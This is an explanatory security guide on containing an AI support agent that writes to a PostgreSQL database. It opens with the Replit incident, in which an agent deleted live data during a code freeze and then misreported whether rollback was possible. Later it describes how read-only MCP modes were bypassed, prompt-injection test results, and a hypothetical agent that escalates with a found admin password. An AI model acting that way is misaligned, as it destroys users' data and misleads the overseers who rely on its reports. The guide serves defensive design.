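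Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune and Gil report that Lemkin retrieved it himself. According to SFist, Replit confirmed that a backup had restored the database and blamed the agent's claim on "hallucination", the usual term for a model generating false statements. A Fast Company article, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, also credits Replit with the recovery. Both versions could be true if Lemkin used a restore function that Replit provided. None of these accounts reports a permanent loss.

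Replit confirmed the deletion itself, so Lemkin's account isn't the only evidence for it. On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and called this unacceptable. He promised a refund and a postmortem, and Replit began to separate its development and production databases.

The wording of the freeze, the number of times he repeated it and the order of events all come from Lemkin's own account. The Stack points out that he published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence, and that "production" overstated the status of such a new project. It also found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin's widely quoted remark that he told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something comes from a video about its other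 errors, including a database of 4,000 fictional people, so it may not refer to the deletion.

The evidence for the exact counts, and for the claim that the agent "panicked", is text the agent wrote. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that Lemkin obtained this text by questioning the agent. He asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed, listed its violations and gave figures of 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. When he asked it to rate the severity of what it had done, it gave a score of 95 out of 100.

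A language model generates a plausible continuation of the conversation so far. Lemkin's question already contained the accusation, so an apology was a likely reply whatever caused the deletion. Many headlines nevertheless treated these replies as a confession. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* notes that Lemkin also had the agent write an apology letter to Replit's support team, and argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a bad idea in any case.

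The replies were also unreliable where someone could check them. The agent correctly reported the deletion but was wrong about the rollback. It described the loss as "months of work", though Lemkin had been working with it for about nine days. An investigator can use such text as a list of claims to check against the database's logs, but not as evidence of a motive. The false statement about rollback can also be explained without a motive. Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, and a model without the documentation could easily generate a wrong answer about a product feature.

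The deletion fits more than one row of the retailer's table. If Lemkin's account is accurate, the agent exceeded its authority by running a destructive command during a freeze. It also erred, because nobody has identified a purpose for the deletion. Replit, as the operator, had let a development agent reach live data, and Lemkin, as the authorised user, had relied on the freeze to protect that data. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent in a conversation, so the database would still accept writes. Lemkin himself posted on 20 July that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in tools like Replit.

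The wrong advice about recovery was a separate danger. According to The Stack, Lemkin seems to have believed it at first. He later told Fortune that he would have challenged it if he had known what he had since learned. If he had never tried the rollback, he might have rebuilt the database by hand or abandoned the project, and the data could have been lost permanently even though it was recoverable. At the retailer, staff should get recovery instructions from PostgreSQL's manual and their own tests, never from the agent that caused the damage.

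### Fallible software or an untrusted source of code

The Replit case revived a dispute about how a threat model should treat the AI model. One side regards it as software that fails more often than other software. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that generative AI "isn't a reliable programming partner". The analyst Torsten Volk said that a model "just predicts what 'sounds right'". Andrew Cornwall, another analyst, said organisations can apply the governance that professional developers already know. On this view, the retailer should test the agent, measure how often it fails and keep it away from tasks where it fails too often, because treating it as an adversary would only lead staff to look for motives, as they did with the confession.

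Dehghantanha and Homayoun take the other side. They call the model an untrusted code generator and want something to validate its output before anything executes it. Their argument is that someone else may have influenced the output, whatever the model's own goals. If a stranger's text can steer the model, the host has to treat a tool call as though the stranger might have written it. They distrust the model's output but count its weights, the numbers that training produces, among the system's trusted components, because tampering with the weights would undermine everything else.

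The two sides agree on more than their vocabulary suggests, since both want checks outside the model. They differ on how much a good test record is worth. Suppose the retailer replays old tickets until the agent has made 1,000 test writes, and none of them is wrong. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit of the true error rate at about 3 divided by the number of trials, with 95 percent confidence. That is 0.3 percent here, so at 400 writes a day the agent could still make

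400 × 0.003 = 1.2 bad writes a day.

That calculation is useful, but it assumes that future tickets resemble the old ones and that failures are independent. An outsider who submits a ticket to cause a bad write breaks the first assumption. Someone who finds wording that works can send it again, and a failure rate measured on honest tickets cannot be used to bound how often it will succeed.

An agent that exceeds its authority breaks the second assumption, with no outsider involved. Suppose the database refuses to let the agent delete a duplicate order. An ordinary program would report the error and stop, but the agent may try something else, such as setting the order's status to "cancelled" or its total to zero. Either change could do as much harm as the deletion. The retailer can plan for a second attempt, as it would with a persistent attacker, without deciding whether the agent wants anything.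 AISI similarly concluded, for its own tests, that good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to respect its limits.

The fallible-software side has a strong argument that treating every write as a possible attack would take too much staff time. If a person at the retailer spent two minutes checking each of the 400 daily writes, the checks would take more than 13 hours a day, and the retailer might as well go back to the refund page. A team that thinks only about manipulation may also neglect ordinary mistakes, such as confusing the price of a filter with the total of an order.

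It is better to use each assumption for a different decision. The retailer can use measured error rates to decide whether the agent is good enough to handle refunds at all, and which kinds of refund deserve a second look. How much power to give the agent's role depends on the worst statement anyone could get the agent to send, so the role should not be able to drop the orders table, however many refunds the agent has handled successfully.

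## Trust boundaries at the edge of the container

The agent's database role limits what the agent can do inside PostgreSQL, and the container limits what its code can do everywhere else. The retailer has to open a few channels out of the container so the agent can read tickets and record refunds, and each channel is a trust boundary where someone must decide what may pass.

The list of channels has to be complete. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a sandbox protects fully only if it covers every relevant effect of the code inside it. A single helper tool running outside the sandbox, or a single unfiltered connection, leaves a gap.

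### Seven crossings

| Crossing | What may pass | Who or what checks it | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounted files | The scripts the agent needs, read-only | The administrator who configures the container | A settings file brings a password in with it |
| Environment variables | Settings that aren't secret | The same administrator | Any script can read the secrets and print them |
| Outbound network traffic | Requests to the model's provider | A proxy outside the container | A script sends customer data to a stranger's server |
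| Local sockets | Connections to the proxy and the MCP server | The program at the other end | A script reaches a service that nobody meant to expose |
| Tool calls | Queries that the task requires | The host, then the MCP server | Any SQL goes on to the database |
| Installed packages | Fixed versions that staff have reviewed | Whoever builds the container's image | A stranger's code runs next to the host |
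| Logs and results | Script output, error messages, replies | The program that receives them | Secrets leak, or false entries mislead staff |

A mounted directory is a part of the machine's disk that the retailer makes visible inside the container. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for companies that run agents on its Claude models, recommends read-only mounts for code that the agent only has to analyse. However, the agent can still read any secrets in a read-only directory, and project directories often contain database passwords and cloud keys. The retailer should therefore copy only the few scripts the agent needs into the container. For temporary files, it can provide a writable directory that exists only in memory and disappears when the container stops.

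Developers often pass passwords to a program through environment variables, which are named values the program receives when it starts. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that an agent given a password this way can reveal it as well as use it, for instance by copying it into a reply. An audit of healthcare agents in *Caging the Agents* (2026) found credentials in shell start-up files, in project directories and in configuration files that any user could read. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, agent software still has no standard practice for handling secrets.

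Outbound traffic needs a list of approved destinations, which a proxy can enforce by receiving each request and forwarding only the permitted ones. If the container has no network connection of its own, as Anthropic suggests, a request that avoids the proxy fails. But unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, it has to rely on the site name that the program supplies, and code can sometimes use an approved name to reach another site. Wang and Zheng (2026) add in *Sandlock* that a program allowed to call a model provider's address may reach an attacker's endpoint through that same address. They want rules that also cover the kind of request and the path on the site.

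A local socket lets programs on the same machine exchange data. The retailer's container needs two, one for the proxy and one for the MCP server. A third, left over from testing, could let a script remove every other restriction if it led to the software that manages the containers.

Tool calls cross the container boundary through the MCP server's socket, and they are the only crossing meant to change live data. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) treats a tool call as a proposal that the surrounding program must authorise, as the retailer's host does with its approval check.

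The agent may try to install a package, which is code that other people wrote, to get a script working. The retailer can put reviewed packages into the container's image, the template the container starts from, and leave public package sites off the proxy's list. The agent will then fail at some tasks until staff add the package it needs, which is a reasonable trade-off.

Outgoing logs are easy to overlook. A script's error message may contain a key or a customer's address, which everyone who reads the log will see. Logs can also carry harmful text back into the container. Zhang and colleagues describe a published flaw in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on people's own computers, that could let outside text into logs a model later read. The retailer should keep its logs outside the container and let code inside add entries but never change old ones, so that a faulty script can't erase the record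 of its own mistake.

### Four kinds of isolation

Programs make system calls to the kernel, the core of an operating system, to open files, start other programs or use the network. The kinds of isolation differ mainly in which kernel handles the system calls from the isolated code.

| Kind | What separates the code | What the retailer must trust | Start-up | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level sandbox (Sandlock) | Rules on one program's files, network and system calls | The machine's kernel and a supervisor program | 6 ms | Rules for each tool |
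| Container (Docker) | A separate view of files, processes and network | The machine's kernel | 300 ms | Images to maintain |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | That program, and the part of the real kernel it uses | 200 ms | Slow file access |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | A full kernel of its own on simulated hardware | The software that simulates the hardware | 100 ms | Hardware support, more complex setup |

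The start-up times are rough figures from Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock.

A container shares the machine's kernel, so code inside it can exploit a kernel flaw directly. Docker filters system calls by default, but according to *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), the filter in a recent version still allows 361 unconditionally. The retailer can supply a stricter filter, remove the container's administrative powers, run its programs as an ordinary user and cap their memory. Anthropic rates a container's strength as "setup dependent" because it varies with these settings.

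Sandlock restricts a single program, and anything that program starts, without a container. Its rules cover files, network destinations, resources such as memory, and events that occur while the program runs. The kernel enforces the rules that need no information from the running program, such as which directories a script may read. A supervisor outside the restricted program decides the rest, such as whether the rules allow the address a script is about to contact. If neither can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the request.

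Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, and Sandlock allowed or blocked each request as its rules required. For instance, it refused a connection to an unlisted host and stopped a program that asked for too much memory. These checks show that the rules work in ordinary use but give little evidence of how they would hold up against a determined attacker, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model. They recommend a small virtual machine, or microVM, for hostile code from several customers on one machine.

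gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the code and the real one. The Sentry answers most system calls itself and may use only a restricted part of the machine's kernel. A slightly more trusted companion process handles what the Sentry can't do alone. Anthropic estimates that pure calculation runs at full speed under gVisor, while simple system calls take about twice as long and programs that constantly open and close files can be 10 to 200 times slower.

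A microVM goes further by giving the code its own complete kernel. An attacker who took over that kernel would still have to break the software that simulates the hardware. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), the host can restrict a Firecracker microVM to a chosen set of channels. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends heavily on the simulation software. *SideKernel* (2026) accepts that microVMs isolate better than containers but leaves open how they compare with strict process-level rules, because the answer depends on the threat model. Any of these barriers can have flaws that let code escape, so the retailer should install security updates promptly.

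Speed shouldn't decide the matter for the retailer. If the agent ran 2,000 scripts a day, each in a fresh container, starting them would take

2,000 × 0.3 seconds = 600 seconds,

or ten minutes spread over the day. A programmer who waits for dozens of short commands a minute would notice the delay, but a customer who waits for an answer to a ticket wouldn't. The larger cost of a stronger barrier is the staff time to set it up and maintain it.

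### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is the set of parts whose failure breaks the protection. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a monitor that checks the file and network requests leaving an agent's virtual machine. Their base consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the machine that runs both. It must resist tampering, mediate every request and be small enough for people to check. The agent and its model are outside the base, so the design assumes the agent may be fully hostile.

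Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list is longer and includes the model's weights, the sandbox, the store of secrets and the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model. The two lists differ because they are meant for different guarantees. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing leaves without passing the monitor, which holds however badly the model behaves. A guarantee that the agent will issue only correct refunds also depends on the model.

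The retailer should therefore list the components that each promise depends on separately. "No script can reach the open internet" depends on the kernel, the container's configuration and the proxy. "Staff approve every large refund" also depends on the host, which performs the approval check. In the example system, the host runs inside the container, next to code that the model wrote, so a script could open the MCP server's socket and send its own query, bypassing the approval check. *aiAuthZ* (2026) identifies the same problem in agent gateways, which govern only the tools routed through them.

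The retailer could move the approval check out of the container to the MCP server, where it applies to queries from any sender. It can also run each script inside the container in a process-level sandbox that has no access to the socket. Sandlock can wrap individual commands this way, adding process-level isolation to the container's own.

### A proxy that holds the credential

Secrets also belong outside the container, where scripts can't read them. The host needs one secret for every prompt it sends, namely the key that identifies the retailer to the model's provider. In the arrangement that Anthropic recommends, the proxy holds this key:

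1. An administrator stores the key in the proxy and lists the destinations for which the proxy may use it.
2. The container starts without the key and without a network connection. Its only route to the provider is the proxy's socket.
3. The host sends its request to the proxy with no key attached.
4. The proxy checks the request against its rules. In *Caging the Agents*, these cover the destination, the rate of requests and their size.
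5. If the request passes, the proxy adds the key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
6. The provider checks the key and replies. The proxy records the exchange and returns the reply to the host.

Step 5 is possible because the host's request reaches the proxy unencrypted. Many programs encrypt their requests all the way to the destination, so a proxy can't read them or add a key. The retailer could install the proxy's certificate in the container so that the proxy can decrypt such traffic and encrypt it again. A simpler option is to offer the service as a tool that runs outside the container. The MCP server already does this for the database.

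In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested such an arrangement with 16 probes from inside a sandbox, all of which had the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it held no key. No key appeared in the environment variables, in the usual files, or in the responses from three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the product, and they describe the test as small. They also report a connection that failed because the product put the key in the wrong part of the request, though the key did not leak.

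A thief can use a stolen key from anywhere until someone cancels it, but access through a proxy ends when the container stops. However, the agent can still do whatever the credential permits. If a customer's message persuades the agent to refund $300 for a $30 filter, the retailer loses $270 even though the database password never leaves the MCP server.

Kenney and colleagues scored several threats before and after adding their proxy, on a scale up to 25. The score for stealing a credential by sending it to another site fell from 20 to 4, while the score for a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the difference makes sense because the proxy does not take write authority away from a valid token.

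Time and rate limits don't remove this weakness because, as *AgentCap* (2026) points out, they can't distinguish a legitimate call from one that an attacker directs within the same limits. If the retailer allowed 50 refunds an hour, a fraudulent refund could be one of the 50. *AgentCap* proposes checking where the values in each request came from, so that a request with an amount taken from a stranger's text would fail. Jin, Guo and Cheung propose that a program outside the sandbox offer the agent a few narrow actions instead of the credential. Unlike hiding the key, both proposals restrict what a request may do.

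### Isolation and authorisation

Isolation controls where code can reach, and authorisation controls which requests may take effect. Buying a stronger sandbox improves only the first. For the retailer's data, the argument runs as follows:

1. Isolation limits what code in the container can do to the machine, and to anything else that the retailer hasn't connected to the container.
2. The retailer has deliberately connected the container to the database, because the agent's job is to change records there.
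3. What a request on that connection can change depends on the privileges of its database role and on any checks along the way.
4. Stronger isolation changes neither the privileges nor the checks.

Stronger isolation alone doesn't protect live data from the agent. gVisor's *Security Model* makes a similar point about its own product, that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture" and an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if a service within reach will do the damage.

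Someone might reject premise 2 and disconnect the agent. The agent could then write its proposed refunds to a file for another program to apply. This can be a good design, but it moves the question of authorisation to the other program, which needs write access and some rule for deciding which proposals to accept.

Premise 4 stands even though some sandboxes inspect requests. Sandlock, for example, can filter web requests by site and path. But every call to the retailer's one tool goes to the same site and path, so such a filter could not tell a $30 refund from the deletion of all orders. A filter that read the SQL could tell them apart, but it would then be making authorisation decisions, even if it were part of the sandbox product.

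Hempel and colleagues separate the barrier around the agent from the rules for releasing its requests. Their monitor releases requests that a written policy allows, refuses those it forbids, and holds doubtful ones until a second model or a person decides. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection, the monitor reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0 percent to 2.7 percent, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without protection. A stricter version that refused every doubtful request stopped attacks about equally well, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of legitimate tasks, compared with 85.1 percent under the full version. Both versions used the same barrier, so the difference came from the release rules.

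Published flaws in real agent software also suggest that authorisation deserves separate attention. Zhang and colleagues place a boundary at each of five points and ask one question there:

- Before text enters a prompt, is it safe to place among trusted instructions?
- Before a value reaches a program that will execute it, is it safe to pass on?
- Before an action touches a file or other resource, does it stay within its limits?
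- Before a web request, log entry or error message goes out, is it safe to send?
- When a request arrives, may this caller use this function?

A review of 446 security advisories for OpenClaw found that the largest group, 77, concerned ways around an authorisation check. Another 31 involved access to files outside the permitted directory, and 30 involved input that could end up as a command. These counts come from one project and depend on what people looked for, so they don't give the rate of such flaws in the retailer's software. But they show that a missing permission check is a common programming error in an agent's own code, which a stronger container wouldn't fix.

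Automated scanning helps only partly. A standard scanner pointed to an affected file in 21.7 percent of the 217 newest advisories, and rules written for agents raised this to 66.8 percent. A second scanner improved from 13.8 to 75.1 percent. But on current OpenClaw code, only 6 of 50 sampled warnings were correct. The rules were also less effective when the fault was that the agent did something nobody intended, since a scanner cannot determine which refunds the retailer meant to allow.

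### A sealed container with an administrator's password

Suppose a container has no flaws. Code inside it can't read any file on the host machine or contact any address except the database, which it reaches directly. But someone has left an administrator's database password in an environment variable.

The agent tries to correct one order, but the database refuses the change under the agent's usual role. The agent then finds the password for a more privileged role and logs in with it. It can now drop the orders table, grant itself new privileges or, if the audit log is a table in the same database, delete it. No code has escaped the container, and its isolation has worked as intended. Using a microVM instead would not prevent any of these actions. Replacing the password with one for a narrow role would prevent all of them with almost no effort.

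Isolation is still useful in this case, because the perfect container protects everything except the database. Now suppose the database role is narrow but the container is weak. Code that escapes the container can read the MCP server's files and log in to PostgreSQL without going through that server's checks. It may also find credentials unrelated to the agent, such as a token for the hosting provider or the password to the backup store. The retailer ranks backups highest, and the agent's role alone gave no access to them.

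Permissions depend on isolation. The MCP server can block a query only if the query has to pass through it, and the container closes the other routes. Hempel and colleagues call isolation necessary but not sufficient.

How much isolation the agent needs depends on what else is on the machine. The retailer should first narrow the role, remove every password from the container and move the backup credentials to a different machine. If escaping the container would then add little to the agent's existing access, a carefully configured container may be enough. If the machine must also hold the backup credentials, or if the agent regularly runs unreviewed packages, a microVM is worth the extra work.

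## The database connection: which layer can refuse a write

The container has to let refunds through, so a later layer must be able to refuse a bad one. Several layers could do this, but some are much easier to bypass than others.

### The seam and the container's edge

The seam is the last point on a given write path where something can refuse a request before it changes live data. It is easy to confuse with the container's edge, where a request leaves the sandbox, because the two are close together for a tool call. When a request crosses the edge, it has not yet changed the database, and the MCP server, the database role or a rule on the table may still stop it.

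Every write path has a point where the write can be refused, including paths that never touch the container. If an administrator logs in from a laptop, PostgreSQL can refuse the write. If a deletion goes through the hosting provider's control plane, the provider has to refuse it, because the request never passes through PostgreSQL.

A change of settings can also change which layer is able to refuse a write. If the agent's role is allowed to do anything, PostgreSQL will refuse very little, and the MCP server's check is the last one that could stop a harmful statement. Anyone who gets a query past that check, or connects to the database with a stolen password, can change whatever they like.

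A check can't stop requests that join the path after it, so the retailer should enforce its hard limits at the database connection, the last point on the path. PostgreSQL receives a statement and a role, while the host has the ticket, the customer's name and the whole conversation. The retailer should therefore use earlier layers for decisions that depend on the ticket.

### One write through eight layers

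The statement that raises the pending $30 refund on order 81726 to $300 passes through up to eight layers between the model and the disk that might stop it. Three tests help to judge each layer: whether the agent's output can alter its check, whether the check examines the statement's effect or only its wording, and whether it covers every connection to the database.

| Layer | Can the agent's output alter it? | What it examines | Connections covered |
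|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Nothing, as it only influences the model | This agent's |
| Tool list | No, if staff fix it outside the container | The tool's name and arguments | Those through this MCP server |
| MCP server's query check | Often, through unusual wording | The wording | Those through this MCP server |
| Database proxy | Often, for the same reason | Usually the wording | Those through the proxy |
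| Database role | No, unless it owns tables or can grant privileges | The operation, the tables and the columns | All under that role |
| Row-level security | No, with the same exceptions | Each row concerned | All except exempt roles |
| Constraints and triggers | Only if the role can alter the table | The new values or the rows changed | Nearly all |
| Commit | The agent can send the commit itself | Conflicts and postponed checks | All |

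The prompt may forbid refunds above the price of the returned item. That makes the model less likely to produce the $300 statement, but it can't block the statement if the model produces it anyway. Lemkin's code freeze likewise did not stop the deletion at Replit.

The tool list can prevent an agent from issuing some SQL statements. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a server that accepts no SQL from the agent. Instead, the agent calls one of seven tools with typed arguments, such as one that updates a record, and the server builds the SQL. None of the tools can drop a table. Administrators choose which tables each role can use and can switch off individual tools. However, all seven tools are on by default, including the one that deletes records, and the sample setup lets anonymous callers perform every operation on a customers table. Even a well-configured update tool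 would accept a wrong value, such as $300 instead of $30, if the agent's role may change that column.

The MCP server's query check and a database proxy both read SQL before it reaches PostgreSQL. The database proxy sits between client programs and the database server, and is separate from the proxy that holds the model provider's key. Either the query check or the database proxy could refuse all updates to the refunds table, if it detects them.

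Inside PostgreSQL, the role's privileges determine whether the agent may update the amount column, and row-level security determines which rows it may update. Constraints are rules about the values a table accepts, and triggers are code that PostgreSQL runs automatically when a table changes. Either could refuse a refund larger than the item's price, whether it came from the agent or the staff's refund page.

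At commit, PostgreSQL can reject a write for only a few remaining reasons. It can postpone some constraint checks until then. Under serializable, the strictest isolation level in *SET TRANSACTION*, it also cancels a transaction when the combined result could not have come from running the transactions one at a time. This prevents simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other, but a $300 refund running on its own would go through.

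### "Read-only" modes that let writes through

Many MCP servers for databases have a read-only mode that is supposed to pass on only harmless queries. The retailer's agent has to write, so it can't rely on such a mode, but the published failures of these modes are good evidence of how checks placed in the tool can fail.

The earliest of these servers came from Anthropic, which released a PostgreSQL server in November 2024 as a reference for other developers. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how it handled a request:

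1. The server took a database connection from a shared pool and opened a read-only transaction on it.
2. It ran the agent's query inside that transaction. PostgreSQL itself would refuse an insertion, update or deletion there.
3. It rolled the transaction back and returned the connection to the pool.

This check examined the effect of a query, which most read-only modes don't do. But the server accepted several statements in one request, so one statement could end the transaction early and PostgreSQL would then treat the rest as ordinary writes. The design failed the first test because the agent's output could switch off the protection.

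A narrow role would have prevented the unauthorised writes but left a smaller problem. The server reused connections, so a setting changed by one request stayed in force for the next. An attacker could set a time limit of one millisecond, causing other people's queries on that connection to fail. The corrected version accepts one statement per request and discards the connection afterwards.

Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and deprecated the server in July. The package site still carried the faulty version, which was downloaded about 21,000 times a week in August. Nobody knows how many of those downloads led to a connection to live data, since automated builds also download packages.

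A similar weakness appeared in 2026 in the AI assistant of pgAdmin, a graphical tool for managing PostgreSQL. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12045* describes how someone who could influence the database content the assistant read might get it to run SQL outside its read-only transaction. The first fix was incomplete. According to pgAdmin's August release announcement (2026), the assistant's guard and PostgreSQL interpreted quoted text differently, so a crafted request could still end the transaction.

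In September 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed two flaws in the PostgreSQL server that it publishes as AWS Labs. The first, described in AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), was an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. An outsider could put SQL into content that a legitimate user later submitted to the server, and that SQL could modify data even in read-only mode.

The second flaw was more serious. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes how a query could run commands on the database host's operating system even when the server was in its default read-only mode. This worked only if a company ran its own PostgreSQL and had connected the server under a superuser (a role exempt from privilege checks) or a role with permission to run programs on the host. Version 1.1.7 of the server fixed both flaws. Until a company installed it, whether the second flaw could do any harm depended on the database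 role.

### Why wording is a poor guide to effect

A check that reads a query has to predict what PostgreSQL will do with it. The check and the database may divide the same text into different statements. pgAdmin's guard failed this way, and so did the one in AWS Labs' MySQL server. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), comments inside a statement could keep the AWS check from recognising it. Any difference between the two interpretations could let a write past the check, and database developers keep adding syntax that the check must also interpret.

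A list of forbidden words or commands also has to be complete, but SQL offers many ways to change data, and extensions add more. In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki reports that a read-only tool in ProxySQL, a database proxy, checked each query against a weak list of this kind and then forwarded the original text. Putting the check in a proxy didn't make it any better at predicting what a query would do.

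A more careful check analyses the structure of the query. Postgres MCP Pro, another server for agents, used such a check in its restricted mode to look for forbidden functions. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), the check missed one place in a query where a function can appear. Attackers could use the gap to read files on the database's host, but not to change data.

Even a perfect analysis of a query's text can miss a write, because the query's effect also depends on code stored in the database. Suppose the retailer's programmers wrote a function that returns an order's total and also saves the corrected total in the table. A query that calls it looks like a request to read one number. PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories* confirms that functions of the default kind may modify the database. Triggers add effects that don't appear in the query. To predict the outcome, the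 check would need the current definition of every function and trigger.

One kind of text check does work. Like the old refund page, the MCP server can be limited to a short list of statements that staff have read and tested in advance, with blanks for the values. Text checks are weak when they have to judge SQL that nobody has seen before.

### A narrow role as the boundary

AWS reaches the same conclusion from flaws in its own software. In both PostgreSQL bulletins, it calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges "the strongest control" because PostgreSQL then enforces the limit on any SQL it receives, and the query check becomes a second layer. For its MySQL server, AWS calls the read-only mode "best-effort" and says the database user's permissions are the effective boundary.

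The advice is sound, although AWS has an interest in giving it, since it makes customers responsible for much of the damage. A role passes the first test as long as the agent can't change its own privileges. PostgreSQL also checks those privileges after it has interpreted the query, so the check and the execution use the same interpretation. The same limits apply if someone steals the password and connects without the MCP server.

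The query check is worth keeping. It can stop an accidental deletion before it reaches the database and return an error that explains which tool to use. It can also block a write that the grants allow by mistake, since grants are easy to get wrong in an old database with hundreds of tables.

For agents that only read, AWS recommends granting only read privileges and also making every transaction under the role read-only. The missing write privileges provide most of the protection, because a session can change PostgreSQL's read-only default. For that reason, postgresqlco.nf's reference page *default_transaction_read_only* calls the setting "not really a security setting". The blog series *All Your GUCs in a Row* describes it as "a guardrail, not a sandbox" and adds that temporary tables stay writable.

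Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a stricter read-only setting for Google's hosted PostgreSQL. An administrator can lock it so that nothing in the session can switch it off, and it also blocks many functions with side effects. That would fix the weakness in the PostgreSQL default, but it doesn't help with an agent that has to write to the database to issue refunds.

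### The agent's role in SQL

The retailer starts with a role that has no permissions and adds the ones the agent's tasks require. All the tables in this example are in a schema (a named group of tables) called `shop`.

```sql
BEGIN;

CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO support_agent;

-- Reads on named tables
GRANT SELECT ON shop.tickets, shop.orders,
                shop.order_items, shop.refunds
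  TO support_agent;

-- Updates on named columns
GRANT UPDATE (reply, status) ON shop.tickets TO support_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (delivery_address) ON shop.orders TO support_agent;

-- Address changes only before the parcel is packed
CREATE POLICY shop_all ON shop.orders
  TO web_shop USING (true);
CREATE POLICY agent_read ON shop.orders
  FOR SELECT TO support_agent USING (true);
CREATE POLICY agent_edit ON shop.orders
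  FOR UPDATE TO support_agent USING (status = 'unpacked');
ALTER TABLE shop.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

COMMIT;
```

The agent can't change a price, delete an order or add a row to the refunds table directly. It can't read the customers table either, and doesn't need to, because each order already includes its delivery address. The $300 statement now fails because the role doesn't have permission to update refunds.

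The agent needs to read the orders it corrects. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a chapter from the PostgreSQL manual, notes that almost any useful update also requires the right to read, because the statement has to find the rows it changes. A role with the right to read and the right to update even one column can also lock rows, so a poorly written query from the agent could still hold up checkout.

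The last policy enforces the lock on packed orders. The agent can no longer get around the lock by briefly resetting an order's status, because it can't update the status column. The policy depends only on the row itself, as PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* recommends, because a policy that looks up other tables can act on outdated values when two transactions run at once.

The policy for `web_shop`, the website's own role, prevents an outage. Once row-level security is on, PostgreSQL hides every row from ordinary roles that have no policy, so without it the website's queries would return no orders. The warehouse and payments programs need policies too if they use this table.

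PostgreSQL returns an error if a role lacks a privilege, but if a row-level security policy excludes a row, an update to that row succeeds and changes zero rows. The agent might then tell the customer that it has corrected the address. The MCP server should report zero changed rows as a refusal.

Restricting the agent further, to orders from the customer whose ticket it is handling, would be useful, but PostgreSQL would need that customer's number. Many applications store it in a session setting for the policy to read. An agent that can send arbitrary SQL can change that setting, so the policy would fail the first test. It is safer to give the agent a narrow tool and have the MCP server fill in the customer's number.

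Refunds go through a stored procedure, a small program kept in the database. PostgreSQL calls this kind a function. The retailer first adds a `refunded` column to the table of ordered items and fills it with the total already refunded on each one. An administrator then runs the following:

```sql
BEGIN;

CREATE ROLE refund_writer NOLOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO refund_writer;
GRANT SELECT ON shop.order_items TO refund_writer;
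GRANT UPDATE (refunded) ON shop.order_items TO refund_writer;
GRANT INSERT ON shop.refunds TO refund_writer;

CREATE FUNCTION shop.refund_item(p_item bigint, p_amount numeric)
RETURNS void
LANGUAGE plpgsql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = shop, pg_temp
AS $$
DECLARE
  v_order bigint;
BEGIN
  UPDATE order_items
     SET refunded = refunded + p_amount
   WHERE item_id = p_item
     AND p_amount > 0
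     AND refunded + p_amount <= price
     AND refunded + p_amount <= 100
  RETURNING order_id INTO v_order;

  IF NOT FOUND THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'refund refused';
  END IF;

  INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, item_id, amount)
  VALUES (v_order, p_item, p_amount);
END;
$$;

ALTER FUNCTION shop.refund_item(bigint, numeric)
  OWNER TO refund_writer;
REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION shop.refund_item(bigint, numeric)
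  FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION shop.refund_item(bigint, numeric)
  TO support_agent;

COMMIT;
```

The caller supplies an item and an amount. The function adds the amount to the item's refund total only if the new total exceeds neither the item's price nor $100. Otherwise it raises an error and changes nothing. For the $30 water filter, a request for $300 fails, and so does a second request for $30. Splitting a refund for the $270 coffee machine into three parts doesn't get around the $100 cap, because the cap applies to the total. Staff handle larger refunds through their own page.

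The price limit in this function doesn't apply to that page, which writes to the refunds table under a different role. If the retailer wants one limit for everybody, it should put the limit in a trigger on the refunds table.

### Superusers and table owners

All these limits assume that the agent connects as `support_agent`. If a developer instead gives the MCP server the account that created the tables, the agent connects as their owner, and owners normally bypass row-level security. PostgreSQL has a "force" option that applies the policies to the owner too, but the owner can still remove the policies or switch row security off. The right to alter or drop a table comes with ownership, and an administrator can't revoke it separately. The role and the row policies therefore both fail the first test for an owner, since the agent could remove them with one statement.

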